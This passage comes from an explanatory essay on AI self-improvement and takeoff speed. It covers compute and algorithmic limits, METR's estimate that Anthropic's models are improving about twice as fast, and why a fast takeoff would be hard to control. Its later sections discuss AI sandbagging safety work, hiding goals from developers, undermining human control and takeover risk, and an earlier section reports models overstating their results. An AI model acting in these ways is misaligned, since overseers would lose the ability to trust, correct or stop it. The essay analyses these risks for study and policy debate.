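They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of neural network, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from about 8 times to 29 times as they required better performance. Extending that trend to the typical computing budget of notable models in 2023 gives an advantage of 352 times. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing computing power between larger models and more data, multiplies this by 3.7. Smaller innovations bring the total to 3,360 times. The transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic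 scale, and both bring larger gains at larger scales.

This means a self-improving AI may not have enough computing power to benefit from its best ideas, and may not recognise them because they can look unimpressive in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on computing power could slow the discovery of algorithms as well as their use. Their result also weakens Davidson's point that progress continued while large experiments became scarcer. Measured progress may have held up because training runs kept growing.

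Estimates of the returns ratio come from years when computing power was growing rapidly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains that if algorithmic gains depend on scale, how much software can improve on a fixed computing budget can depend on the size of that budget. In that case, past efficiency gains may overstate what software could achieve without new chips.

The models in the scaling experiments had at most 29 million weights, so the figure of 352 depends on a very long extrapolation. The analysis also stops at 2023 and leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Another possible explanation, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers found algorithms suited to large scales because they expected computing power to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they might look for and find algorithms that work well with a fixed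 amount of computing power. Nobody has tested this at a leading company, because none has stopped adding chips.

### The growth of computing power

According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity that the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, it grew roughly sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

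Computing capacity at the largest sites has grown faster than the world's total supply. Epoch AI found that the record for the most computing power in a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. This helps companies train larger models.

At 2.5-fold growth a year, a thousandfold increase in computing power takes about seven and a half years. If better software can't replace computing power, AI progress can't run much faster than this for long, however many AI researchers there are.

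Even the present rate may be hard to keep up. A June 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or use their savings. Local opposition is another obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that it got at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

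### Ceilings on capability

Shorter cycles stop helping once there is nothing left to improve. Ord lists several possible limits. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be far less capable than another kind of algorithm using the same computing power. An AI stuck with either approach would eventually stop improving unless it could invent and build a replacement. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world and couldn't predict every chaotic system.

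Training data could impose a lower ceiling. Ord notes that existing data contain little information about some skills, especially those people find hard to put into words. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data, such as better-filtered web pages and better practice problems. Filtering probably gives a one-time boost, but AI could help produce new practice problems. Cunningham and colleagues also cite the opposing view that better algorithms mostly let models learn more from the same data, which would make a shortage less likely.

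Tasks without checkable answers may be a more immediate limit. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results during training and works best when a program can check those results. Ord doubts that current methods could master tasks whose results no program can check, even with unlimited computing power. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work. None of them, including the two that led its capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

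These weaknesses wouldn't necessarily stop the loop. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. Only the narrow ones need to improve for the loop to continue. AI could therefore improve very quickly at programming, mathematics and making code more efficient, but slowly at work that is harder to grade. Such an AI might still discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, and its other abilities could then catch up.

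Some measures can rise without limit even when the ability they measure has a maximum. Ord's example is the average time an AI works before making a mistake. An AI that fails on one task in 100 averages 100 tasks per failure, and one that fails on one in 1,000 averages 1,000. If the first AI stopped making mistakes on those tasks, the measure would go to infinity, but its reliability would only have risen from 99% to 100%, and it might still be unable to do anything harder.

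The height of a ceiling affects where an intelligence explosion ends more than how fast it starts. If the ceiling is a thousand times today's level, growth could be very fast most of the way there. But if an important ceiling is only twice today's level, the loop will slow down almost immediately.

### The phases of an explosion

Ord combines a minimum generation time and a ceiling on capability in a scenario he considers quite plausible. It assumes that each cycle improves the AI by a constant percentage until it gets close to the ceiling. There are four phases, numbered from zero:

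- **Phase 0:** Human researchers do the work, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
- **Phase 1:** AI takes over more of the research and the cycles get shorter. Growth is faster than exponential because the growth rate itself keeps rising.
- **Phase 2:** The cycles can't get any shorter. Capability grows exponentially again, but at a machine pace.
- **Phase 3:** Capability approaches the ceiling, and growth slows until it levels off.

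In this scenario, only phase 1 looks like the growth model with an exponent above 1, so the model could fit that phase well and still be wrong about phase 2. The scale of the explosion depends on how far the cycles shrink in phase 1 and how long phase 2 lasts. If each cycle improves capability by 20%, capability in phase 2 grows about ninefold a year with a minimum cycle of one month, but only 44% a year with a minimum of six months.

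During an explosion, it would be hard to tell which kind of growth was happening. If capability rose by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second and 30% in the third, it would be growing faster than exponentially. If the monthly growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points, capability would always remain finite, but an economist using the standard growth model might conclude from the first three months that it was heading for a vertical asymptote.

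No finite stretch of data can settle the question, because the two conditions in Ord's theorem depend on every future cycle as well as the ones so far. For example, two loops could have identical records for their first 22.5 months, with four cycles of 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and the same gains. In the first loop, cycle times keep halving and the gains never fall, so capability passes every finite level within 24 months of the start. In the second, cycles can't get shorter than 1.5 months, and growth settles into an exponential.

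Measurements of current returns are still useful evidence, but Ord thinks researchers should also study how quickly generation times are falling and how far they could fall. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

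## How far AI now speeds up AI research

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on the share of their research that AI now does, and METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic estimating how much faster the company's models were improving. The numbers range from about 2 to 52, mostly because they measure different things. Claude can make a piece of training code run 52 times as fast, a typical Anthropic engineer merges eight times as much code as before, and the company's models improve perhaps twice as fast. The pace of model improvement matters most for a takeoff and is the hardest of the three to measure.

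### Anthropic's internal figures

Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged before February 2025 and a reported 80% in May 2026. The actual share in May 2026 may have been higher, because the count misses some of Claude's code and some of the remainder was auto-generated rather than written by people. Code per engineer has risen eightfold since 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity rather than quality.

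Some of the extra code does jobs that people would have left undone. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer overseeing it estimated that a person would have needed four years, but nobody would have spent that long on those errors, so Claude didn't save the company four years of work.

The figure of 52 comes from a test that Anthropic gives to every new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI and must make that code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. Anthropic warns that the figure does not measure a speed-up in real training, because it depends on how much room for improvement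 the starting code leaves. AlphaEvolve worked on code that Google's experts had already tuned, and it cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

Another experiment covered more of the research process. Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The floor was the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling was the performance of the strong model after training on correct answers. The score was the share of the gap that a method closed:

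gap closed = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, which cost about $18,000. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, those results would be 64.6% and 79.4%. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another.

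People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The agents also had about ten times as many working hours as two people have in a normal week. The experiment is good evidence that agents can search very effectively when they have a score to aim at, but weaker evidence about whether they would have picked a problem worth solving.

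Anthropic also ran a second version of its test of research judgement. The first version used moments when the researcher had gone off course, and Mythos Preview's suggestions were better than the researcher's choice in 64% of cases. The second used 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. An AI running its own project would face both kinds of moment without knowing which kind it was in.

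### From more code to more research

In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out the gain from the eightfold rise in code instead. In the simplest version of his model, staff spent half their time coding before AI, and coding and other work contribute equally to research. If code output rises by a factor *M* and coding took a fraction β of the time, a researcher's output rises by:

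*M*<sup>β</sup> = 8<sup>0.5</sup> ≈ 2.8

The result depends little on how well code substitutes for other work. If people divide their time in the best way, it is about 2.7 with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and about 2.9 with an elasticity of 2. If every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, code output could at most have doubled, however fast coding became. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher can do.

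The calculation, which METR (2026) published as a rough research note, assumes that a line of code is as valuable as it was before 2025. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. One reader objected that when code is easier to produce, a team may test more ideas without finding good ones any more often, in which case the amount of code would rise much more than the value of the research.

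People also give lower figures when asked about the value of their work rather than its speed. In a survey of AI use by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but put the increase in value at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR found tentative reasons to think even these answers were too high.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A company's researchers can work much faster without producing better models much sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) therefore looked at how quickly the models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks,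 computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its AI for the work.

The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace after October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
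| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or from assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are. METR said most alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the range of 1.1 to 2.9 is a better guide to the uncertainty. The team was not unanimous about the overall judgement.

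METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models' scores alone could reflect a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no change in the trend before or after it. Newer unreleased models stayed on the faster trend, and including their scores raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR didn't test these models itself and relied on Anthropic's scores.

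METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the added pace, AI alone would have multiplied the pace by 1.72 on the main estimate, or by 1.32 on the estimate that includes all developers.

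Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic removed METR's reasons for it. METR says Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster, which is plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. METR disclosed that one member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work.

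The speed-up so far comes mainly from AI helping people. METR found that AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also judged it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

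### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement, *Research acceleration* (2026), also cautioned that overall progress would probably be slower than the growth in measures such as the amount of code.

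OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up with the same main title, estimated that in October agents completed without help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

These figures cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. If researchers hand over harder tasks as their trust grows, the success rate will understate the agents' improvement, but it will overstate how much of the whole job agents can do if researchers learn not to give them tasks they usually fail. Agents that succeed at 46% of their tasks also save less than 46% of the time those tasks would take, because somebody has to write the instructions, check the results and redo the failures.

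The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and some used as much as $23,000 (Udinmwen 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). The median comes to $600,000 over 250 working days, which is comparable to a well-paid researcher's salary. OpenAI's real cost is presumably lower than the list price. But Cunningham and colleagues had thought AI labour was still a small part of research budgets, and by their reckoning a growing share would bring the loop closer to the threshold.

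### Inventing a method and answering an open question

Two independent tests gave agents less well-defined research tasks, and the agents did much worse. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but didn't fully solve the task.

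The results differ greatly from those of Anthropic's supervision experiment, but the two studies used different human baselines. Anthropic compared its agents with what two researchers achieved in a week. Epoch AI required models to match a method that researchers had already found to work, which is a much higher standard than a typical week of research and closer to what a self-sustaining loop would need.

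In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human researchers had already answered in unpublished work. The agents did all of the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the result fits Anthropic's observation that AI is better at carrying out research than at deciding what to do.

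METR's staff found the same weakness when they asked models to design new evaluations of AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Even in programming, work that passes an automatic test may not be good enough to use. METR's *Notes* (2026) describes a study of recent agents' solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified, one of the benchmarks that guided the Darwin Gödel Machine. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests.

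### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks double about every 3.6 months. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour.

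*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) suggests that METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons. The reanalysis accounted for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, including attempts that failed, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if these human times were systematically wrong by as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time.

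Anthropic cites the shortening of the doubling time, from about seven months to about four, as evidence that progress is accelerating, but its three examples show no sign of a recent acceleration. The horizon of its best model rose from four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later, doubling every 2.7 months. It then rose to 12 hours in another year, doubling every four months. Three models are too few to establish a slowdown, but they show how much the starting point affects whether progress appears to be accelerating.

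Horizons on METR's tasks are also much longer than OpenAI's results suggest for everyday research. The best public models complete half of METR's 27-hour tasks, while OpenAI's agents completed slightly less than half of tasks that take two to four hours. The comparison is rough because the models, tasks and estimates of human time all differ. Part of the gap probably arises because METR's tasks are self-contained and have checkable answers, while real tasks have some requirements that a colleague knows but hasn't written down.

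### How much faster researchers have to be

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why AI must have made researchers much more than twice as fast if it has doubled the pace at which models improve. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Capability depends on better algorithms and more computing power for training. Suppose each normally supplies half of the progress. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace (½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2). Algorithmic progress depends on researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments stays fixed, researchers have to work nine times as fast to triple the pace of algorithmic progress (√9 = 3).

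The same steps turn other claims about researchers into a pace of progress.

| Speed-up of researchers | Algorithmic progress | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

Cotra allows that AI may have caused only part of the acceleration, which gives a range of 4 to 9 times. She then raises the estimate to about 10 times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and researchers need even more help to keep up the pace. This is close to the result of informal polls in Anthropic's Slack chat, where staff said on average in October that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work.

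The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra's figure also depends on how easily researchers can make up for scarce computing power, which is still disputed. If this is harder than she assumes, even a 12-fold speed-up would not double the pace.

### What a doubled pace says about feedback

Progress that is twice as fast as before may or may not keep getting faster, depending on the feedback factor, *k*. Suppose people contribute one unit of improvement in every round, and each unit from any source leads to *k* more units in the next round. This table shows the total improvement in each round for two values of *k*.

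| Round | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2.05 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.15 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 4.31 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 12.58 |

With a *k* of 0.5, the pace levels off at twice what people would achieve alone, while with a *k* of 1.05 it passes that level in the second round and keeps rising. A single measurement of a doubled pace would therefore not be enough to tell the two loops apart.

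If the pace has already levelled off, it equals 1/(1 − *k*), so *k* is 1 − 1/pace. AI's share of METR's main estimate is a pace of 1.72, which gives a *k* of 0.42. The estimate that includes all developers gives 0.24. If the overall pace were 3, the top of the range that METR would not find surprising, *k* would be 0.62. All three values are well below the threshold. But if the pace is still climbing, the formula underestimates *k*, because some of the gains from the latest models haven't arrived yet.

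The faster pace gives a reason to think the loop is getting stronger. As ideas get harder to find, a company needs ever more research effort to hold any given pace. With a returns ratio of 1, tripling efficiency every year requires research effort to triple every year too. At twice that pace, both efficiency and research effort would have to grow ninefold each year. Anthropic can't hire people that quickly, so if the faster pace lasts several years, AI must be adding more and more to research. METR's faster period covers only one year, so it doesn't yet show this.

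Anthropic's staff polls offer a crude check. The typical answer rose from 4 times in March to 12 times in October, a threefold rise in seven months. If the company's best models gained 8 points on the capability index in that time, each point raised researchers' output by about 15%, roughly the threshold implied by Cunningham and colleagues' figures. If they gained 14 points, each point raised output by about 8%. Both percentages would fall by about half if experiments matter as much as researchers do. The two polls also differed in their questions and in who answered them, so the threefold rise may not be real. Asking the same people the same question after each new model, and publishing the answers with the model's score, would give a much better estimate of *k*.

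### Optimistic, alarmed and sceptical readings

The AI companies take the most optimistic view. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028. It expects this to make advanced AI cheaper and help with safety research, but adds that this doesn't make rapid recursive self-improvement a desirable goal. Anthropic thinks the most likely outcome is that AI does most of the work while people keep setting directions and judging results. It believes that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that AI could therefore greatly speed up research without good research taste.

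That argument makes it plausible that AI research could run several times faster than today. It is less convincing for a loop that runs without people, because small fixes may run out unless somebody supplies new ideas. Anthropic also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, as Amdahl's law would predict.

Cotra and Mowshowitz are much more alarmed. Cotra calls METR's assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks full automation of AI research may be less than a year away, and that it would probably go very badly if it came so soon. He also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027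 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

Recent forecasting errors give this view some support. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The measured doubling is also not enough to support the one-year extrapolation, which assumes that each gain will keep producing a larger one.

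Sceptics doubt that the gains extend to the hardest parts of research. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told *MIT Technology Review* that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. Brinsa similarly argues that ten quick experiments can still produce nothing worth keeping. Naam's range for *k*, 0.1 to 0.2, predates METR's assessment but is not far below the 0.24 implied by the estimate that includes all developers.

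It has become harder to argue that nothing has changed. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written after an earlier jump in benchmark scores, listed a fluke, extra computing power and a company catching up with its rivals among the possible explanations. Later models have stayed on the faster trend, which makes a fluke less likely, and METR is confident that computing power is not the explanation. Catching up is still possible, because Anthropic's scores show a larger acceleration than those of the whole industry, as they would if it had fallen behind before late 2025 and then recovered.

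## Why a fast takeoff would be hard to control

To control an AI project, people have to notice when something is wrong, agree on what to do, and act before the problem gets worse. Each step can take weeks or months. A fast takeoff would leave less time for them and could also make the problems harder to solve.

### Reviews that finish too late

If AI capability doubled every month and a regulator took six months to review a system, the developer would have a system 64 times as capable by the time the review ended. The gap would be smaller if capability doubled more slowly.

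| Doubling time | Growth during a six-month review |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 3.6 months | 3.2 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |
| 2 weeks | About 8,000 times |

The time horizons METR measures double about every 3.6 months, so by that measure a six-month review is rather out of date when it ends. Outside reviews take months. For example, METR published its review of part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 5 November, almost four months after 15 July, the date of the models it assessed. If capability had doubled every month, the best models would have become about 13 times as capable in that time.

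Some problems go unnoticed for longer than that. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, mentions that Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in its automatic filters for chemical and biological misuse.

A slow review can still work if the developer has to wait for the result. The growth in the table matters only when development continues during the review, as it usually does now. But a company that waits loses ground to its competitors, and it loses more ground per month as progress gets faster.

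People also check less of the work than they used to. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's R&D work done by AI with only light human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Human review slows the self-improvement loop, so a company in a hurry has a reason to cut that review.

Faster progress doesn't necessarily mean that control will fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes the problem as a gap between two quantities:

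*G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*)

Here *C*<sub>AI</sub> stands for AI systems' ability to do things with serious consequences, and *C*<sub>control</sub> for people's ability to understand, monitor and stop those systems. Nobody has a common scale for the two, so the formula is a way to think about the problem, not a measurement. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control, but good safeguards may have enough margin to remain effective. A model in a well-sealed test environment might stay safe through several doublings in capability, while an agent with access to a company's servers might already be unsafe.

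### Whether safety research can keep up

AI safety researcher Paul Christiano points out in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can. This could lead agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they have done. He expects an intelligence explosion to make the problem technically harder and quickly make failure more harmful.

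In a fast takeoff, capability research may speed up more than the safety research needed to keep AI under control, because AI is most useful where a program can check its results. A better training method shows up in benchmark scores, but no simple test can establish whether an AI would still behave well if it could get away with behaving badly.

Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much the speeds of the two kinds of research could differ. If AI does its share of the work ten times as fast as people did, a project where people still have to do 10% of the work runs 5.3 times as fast, while one where they have to do half runs 1.8 times as fast. If each project would have taken a year without AI, the first now takes 2.3 months and the second 6.6 months.

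The main counterargument is that AI can do safety research too. Anthropic's agents have already done far better than two human researchers at getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one, although that problem had a measurable score to optimise. A company with AI labour equivalent to a million researchers could also assign most of it to safety, which would slow its capability research as well.

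A company that used AIs for safety research would still have to know whether to trust their results. An AI with goals of its own might do slightly worse work across thousands of safety tasks, so that no single failure stood out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls this "diffuse sandbagging" and argues that Anthropic would probably prevent it from causing a catastrophe, at least for the kinds of misalignment it considers most likely. That judgement covers models from mid-2026. If a much more capable AI did most of the safety research, people would find it harder to spot work that only looked careful.

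In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls AI companies' plans for using AI to speed up safety research "nebulous". He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that people can't leave every challenge to future AI systems, because some decisions will come before anyone has an AI that is both capable enough to help and trustworthy.

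### Fewer chances to learn from earlier models

Developers learn a lot about safety by using each model before they build the next. Anthropic's case that its newest models are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment rests partly on experience with earlier ones. One limitation the company lists is that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

Experience with one model becomes a weaker guide to the next as the steps between models get bigger. If capability grows tenfold a year and a company releases three models a year, each is about twice as capable as the last. If capability grows a thousandfold a year, each is ten times as capable. The public would have only a few months to learn how each model behaves, and what they learned might not apply to the next one. People outside the company would learn nothing from models it used only internally.

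Christiano was for years the best-known critic of the idea that powerful AI would arrive in such jumps. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will usually build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an extremely intelligent AI would already transform the economy and be almost as powerful militarily, so the world would change obviously and dramatically before the most dangerous systems existed. He called a takeoff slow if the world economy doubled over some four-year period before it first doubled within one year.

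The record since 2018 supports much of this. Language models improved through many imperfect versions, and governments and the public had years to notice them. But continuous progress can still be very fast. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, compares it to Mount Everest, which has a continuous slope that nobody would want to ski down. The essay discusses a forecast by Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

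Christiano now thinks the fast part of takeoff could come soon. In his September statement, he wrote that AI might make more algorithmic progress in the six months after full automation than researchers had made since the transformer appeared almost a decade ago. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. Two months later he was more worried, saying the risk of an AI takeover in the next year was nearer 10% than 1% and citing METR's findings at Anthropic among his reasons (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He describes such numbers as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model.

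Even if he is right about continuity, people may also fail to recognise a warning when they get one. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that experts who disagree about AI R&D start from different assumptions about how the research works. New data may therefore not settle their disagreement, and an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

### Goals that change from one generation to the next

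An AI that improves itself only by editing its own code might deliberately preserve its goals. In a line of trained models, each model gets its goals from its own training, and the previous model may have written the training data, graded the answers or programmed the rewards. A mistake in any of these can affect what the new model tries to do, and the mistake may carry over or grow if that model helps train its successor.

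For example, an AI that grades answers might score confident ones slightly higher, whether or not they are right. Its successor learns to sound confident, then grades the next generation and scores confident answers even higher. After several rounds, the models may be very good at convincing people and no better at finding the truth, even though no person or model intended this.

A model can pass traits to another model through training data in ways that are hard to detect. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on those numbers, and the copy named owls as its favourite animal much more often. A person checking the training data would have found only numbers. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models did not start from the same base model,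 so it would matter most for a company that builds each new model from the last.

Even a small risk per generation adds up. If each new model has a 2% chance of picking up a serious flaw that nobody notices, the chance of at least one is 18% after ten generations and 64% after fifty. If tests catch nine out of ten of these flaws before the next generation begins, the chance after fifty generations falls to about 10%. These figures assume that the risks are independent and that later training never removes a flaw. A company trying to shorten its cycles will be tempted to do less testing between generations.

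Goals don't have to get worse over time. Developers can correct a flaw when they train the next model, and they can use an older, well-understood model to check the data that a newer one produces. An AI that wants people to be able to correct it would also have a reason to build a successor with the same attitude, though it couldn't be certain of success, just as the agents in the Löbian problem can't prove that their successors are safe. The danger is greatest if an AI learns to hide a goal that it expects people to remove. Its good behaviour in tests would then be weak evidence that its goals are safe, and it would have opportunities to influence the next model.

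### A lead of months

If capability doubles every year, a company three months ahead of its nearest rival has a model about 1.2 times as capable as the rival's. With monthly doubling, the same lead makes its model eight times as capable. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Even a six-month lead would make a model 64 times as capable if capability doubled every month.

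A fast takeoff could give one company or government enough of an advantage to overpower its rivals, so those behind would have a strong reason to cut corners on safety. Governments would also find it harder to restrain a company whose AI was far better than their own.

Faster growth makes a lead worth much more but doesn't change its length in time. A company that is three months ahead can still pause for three months without falling behind, and it can use that time for safety work if it is willing to give up its advantage. Leads can also shrink when ideas spread, as AlphaEvolve's design did within five months, or when the leader runs into diminishing returns first.

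Theft could eliminate a company's lead. Constantin reports that Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have better security. If a company whose methods had been stolen slowed down for safety, whoever had them could race ahead. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their algorithmic work. He thought fixing the security would take at least several months, and possibly six to twelve. He acknowledged that few people agree that the work should stop.

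### Six conditions for a fast catastrophe

A fast takeoff would not in itself be a catastrophe. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, sets out six conditions that would together take the world from a superintelligent AI to a catastrophe, where "fast" means anything from minutes to a couple of weeks:

1. A superintelligent AI exists.
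2. It either has the knowledge it needs already or has to acquire it.
3. If it has to acquire the knowledge, it does so quickly.
4. It quickly turns the knowledge into control over something that can cause a catastrophe.
5. Its knowledge and control are together enough to cause one.
6. The AI, or somebody using it, quickly misuses this ability.

As a formula, where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or":

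superintelligence ∧ (knowledge ∨ fast learning) ∧ fast control ∧ competence ∧ fast misuse ⇒ fast catastrophe

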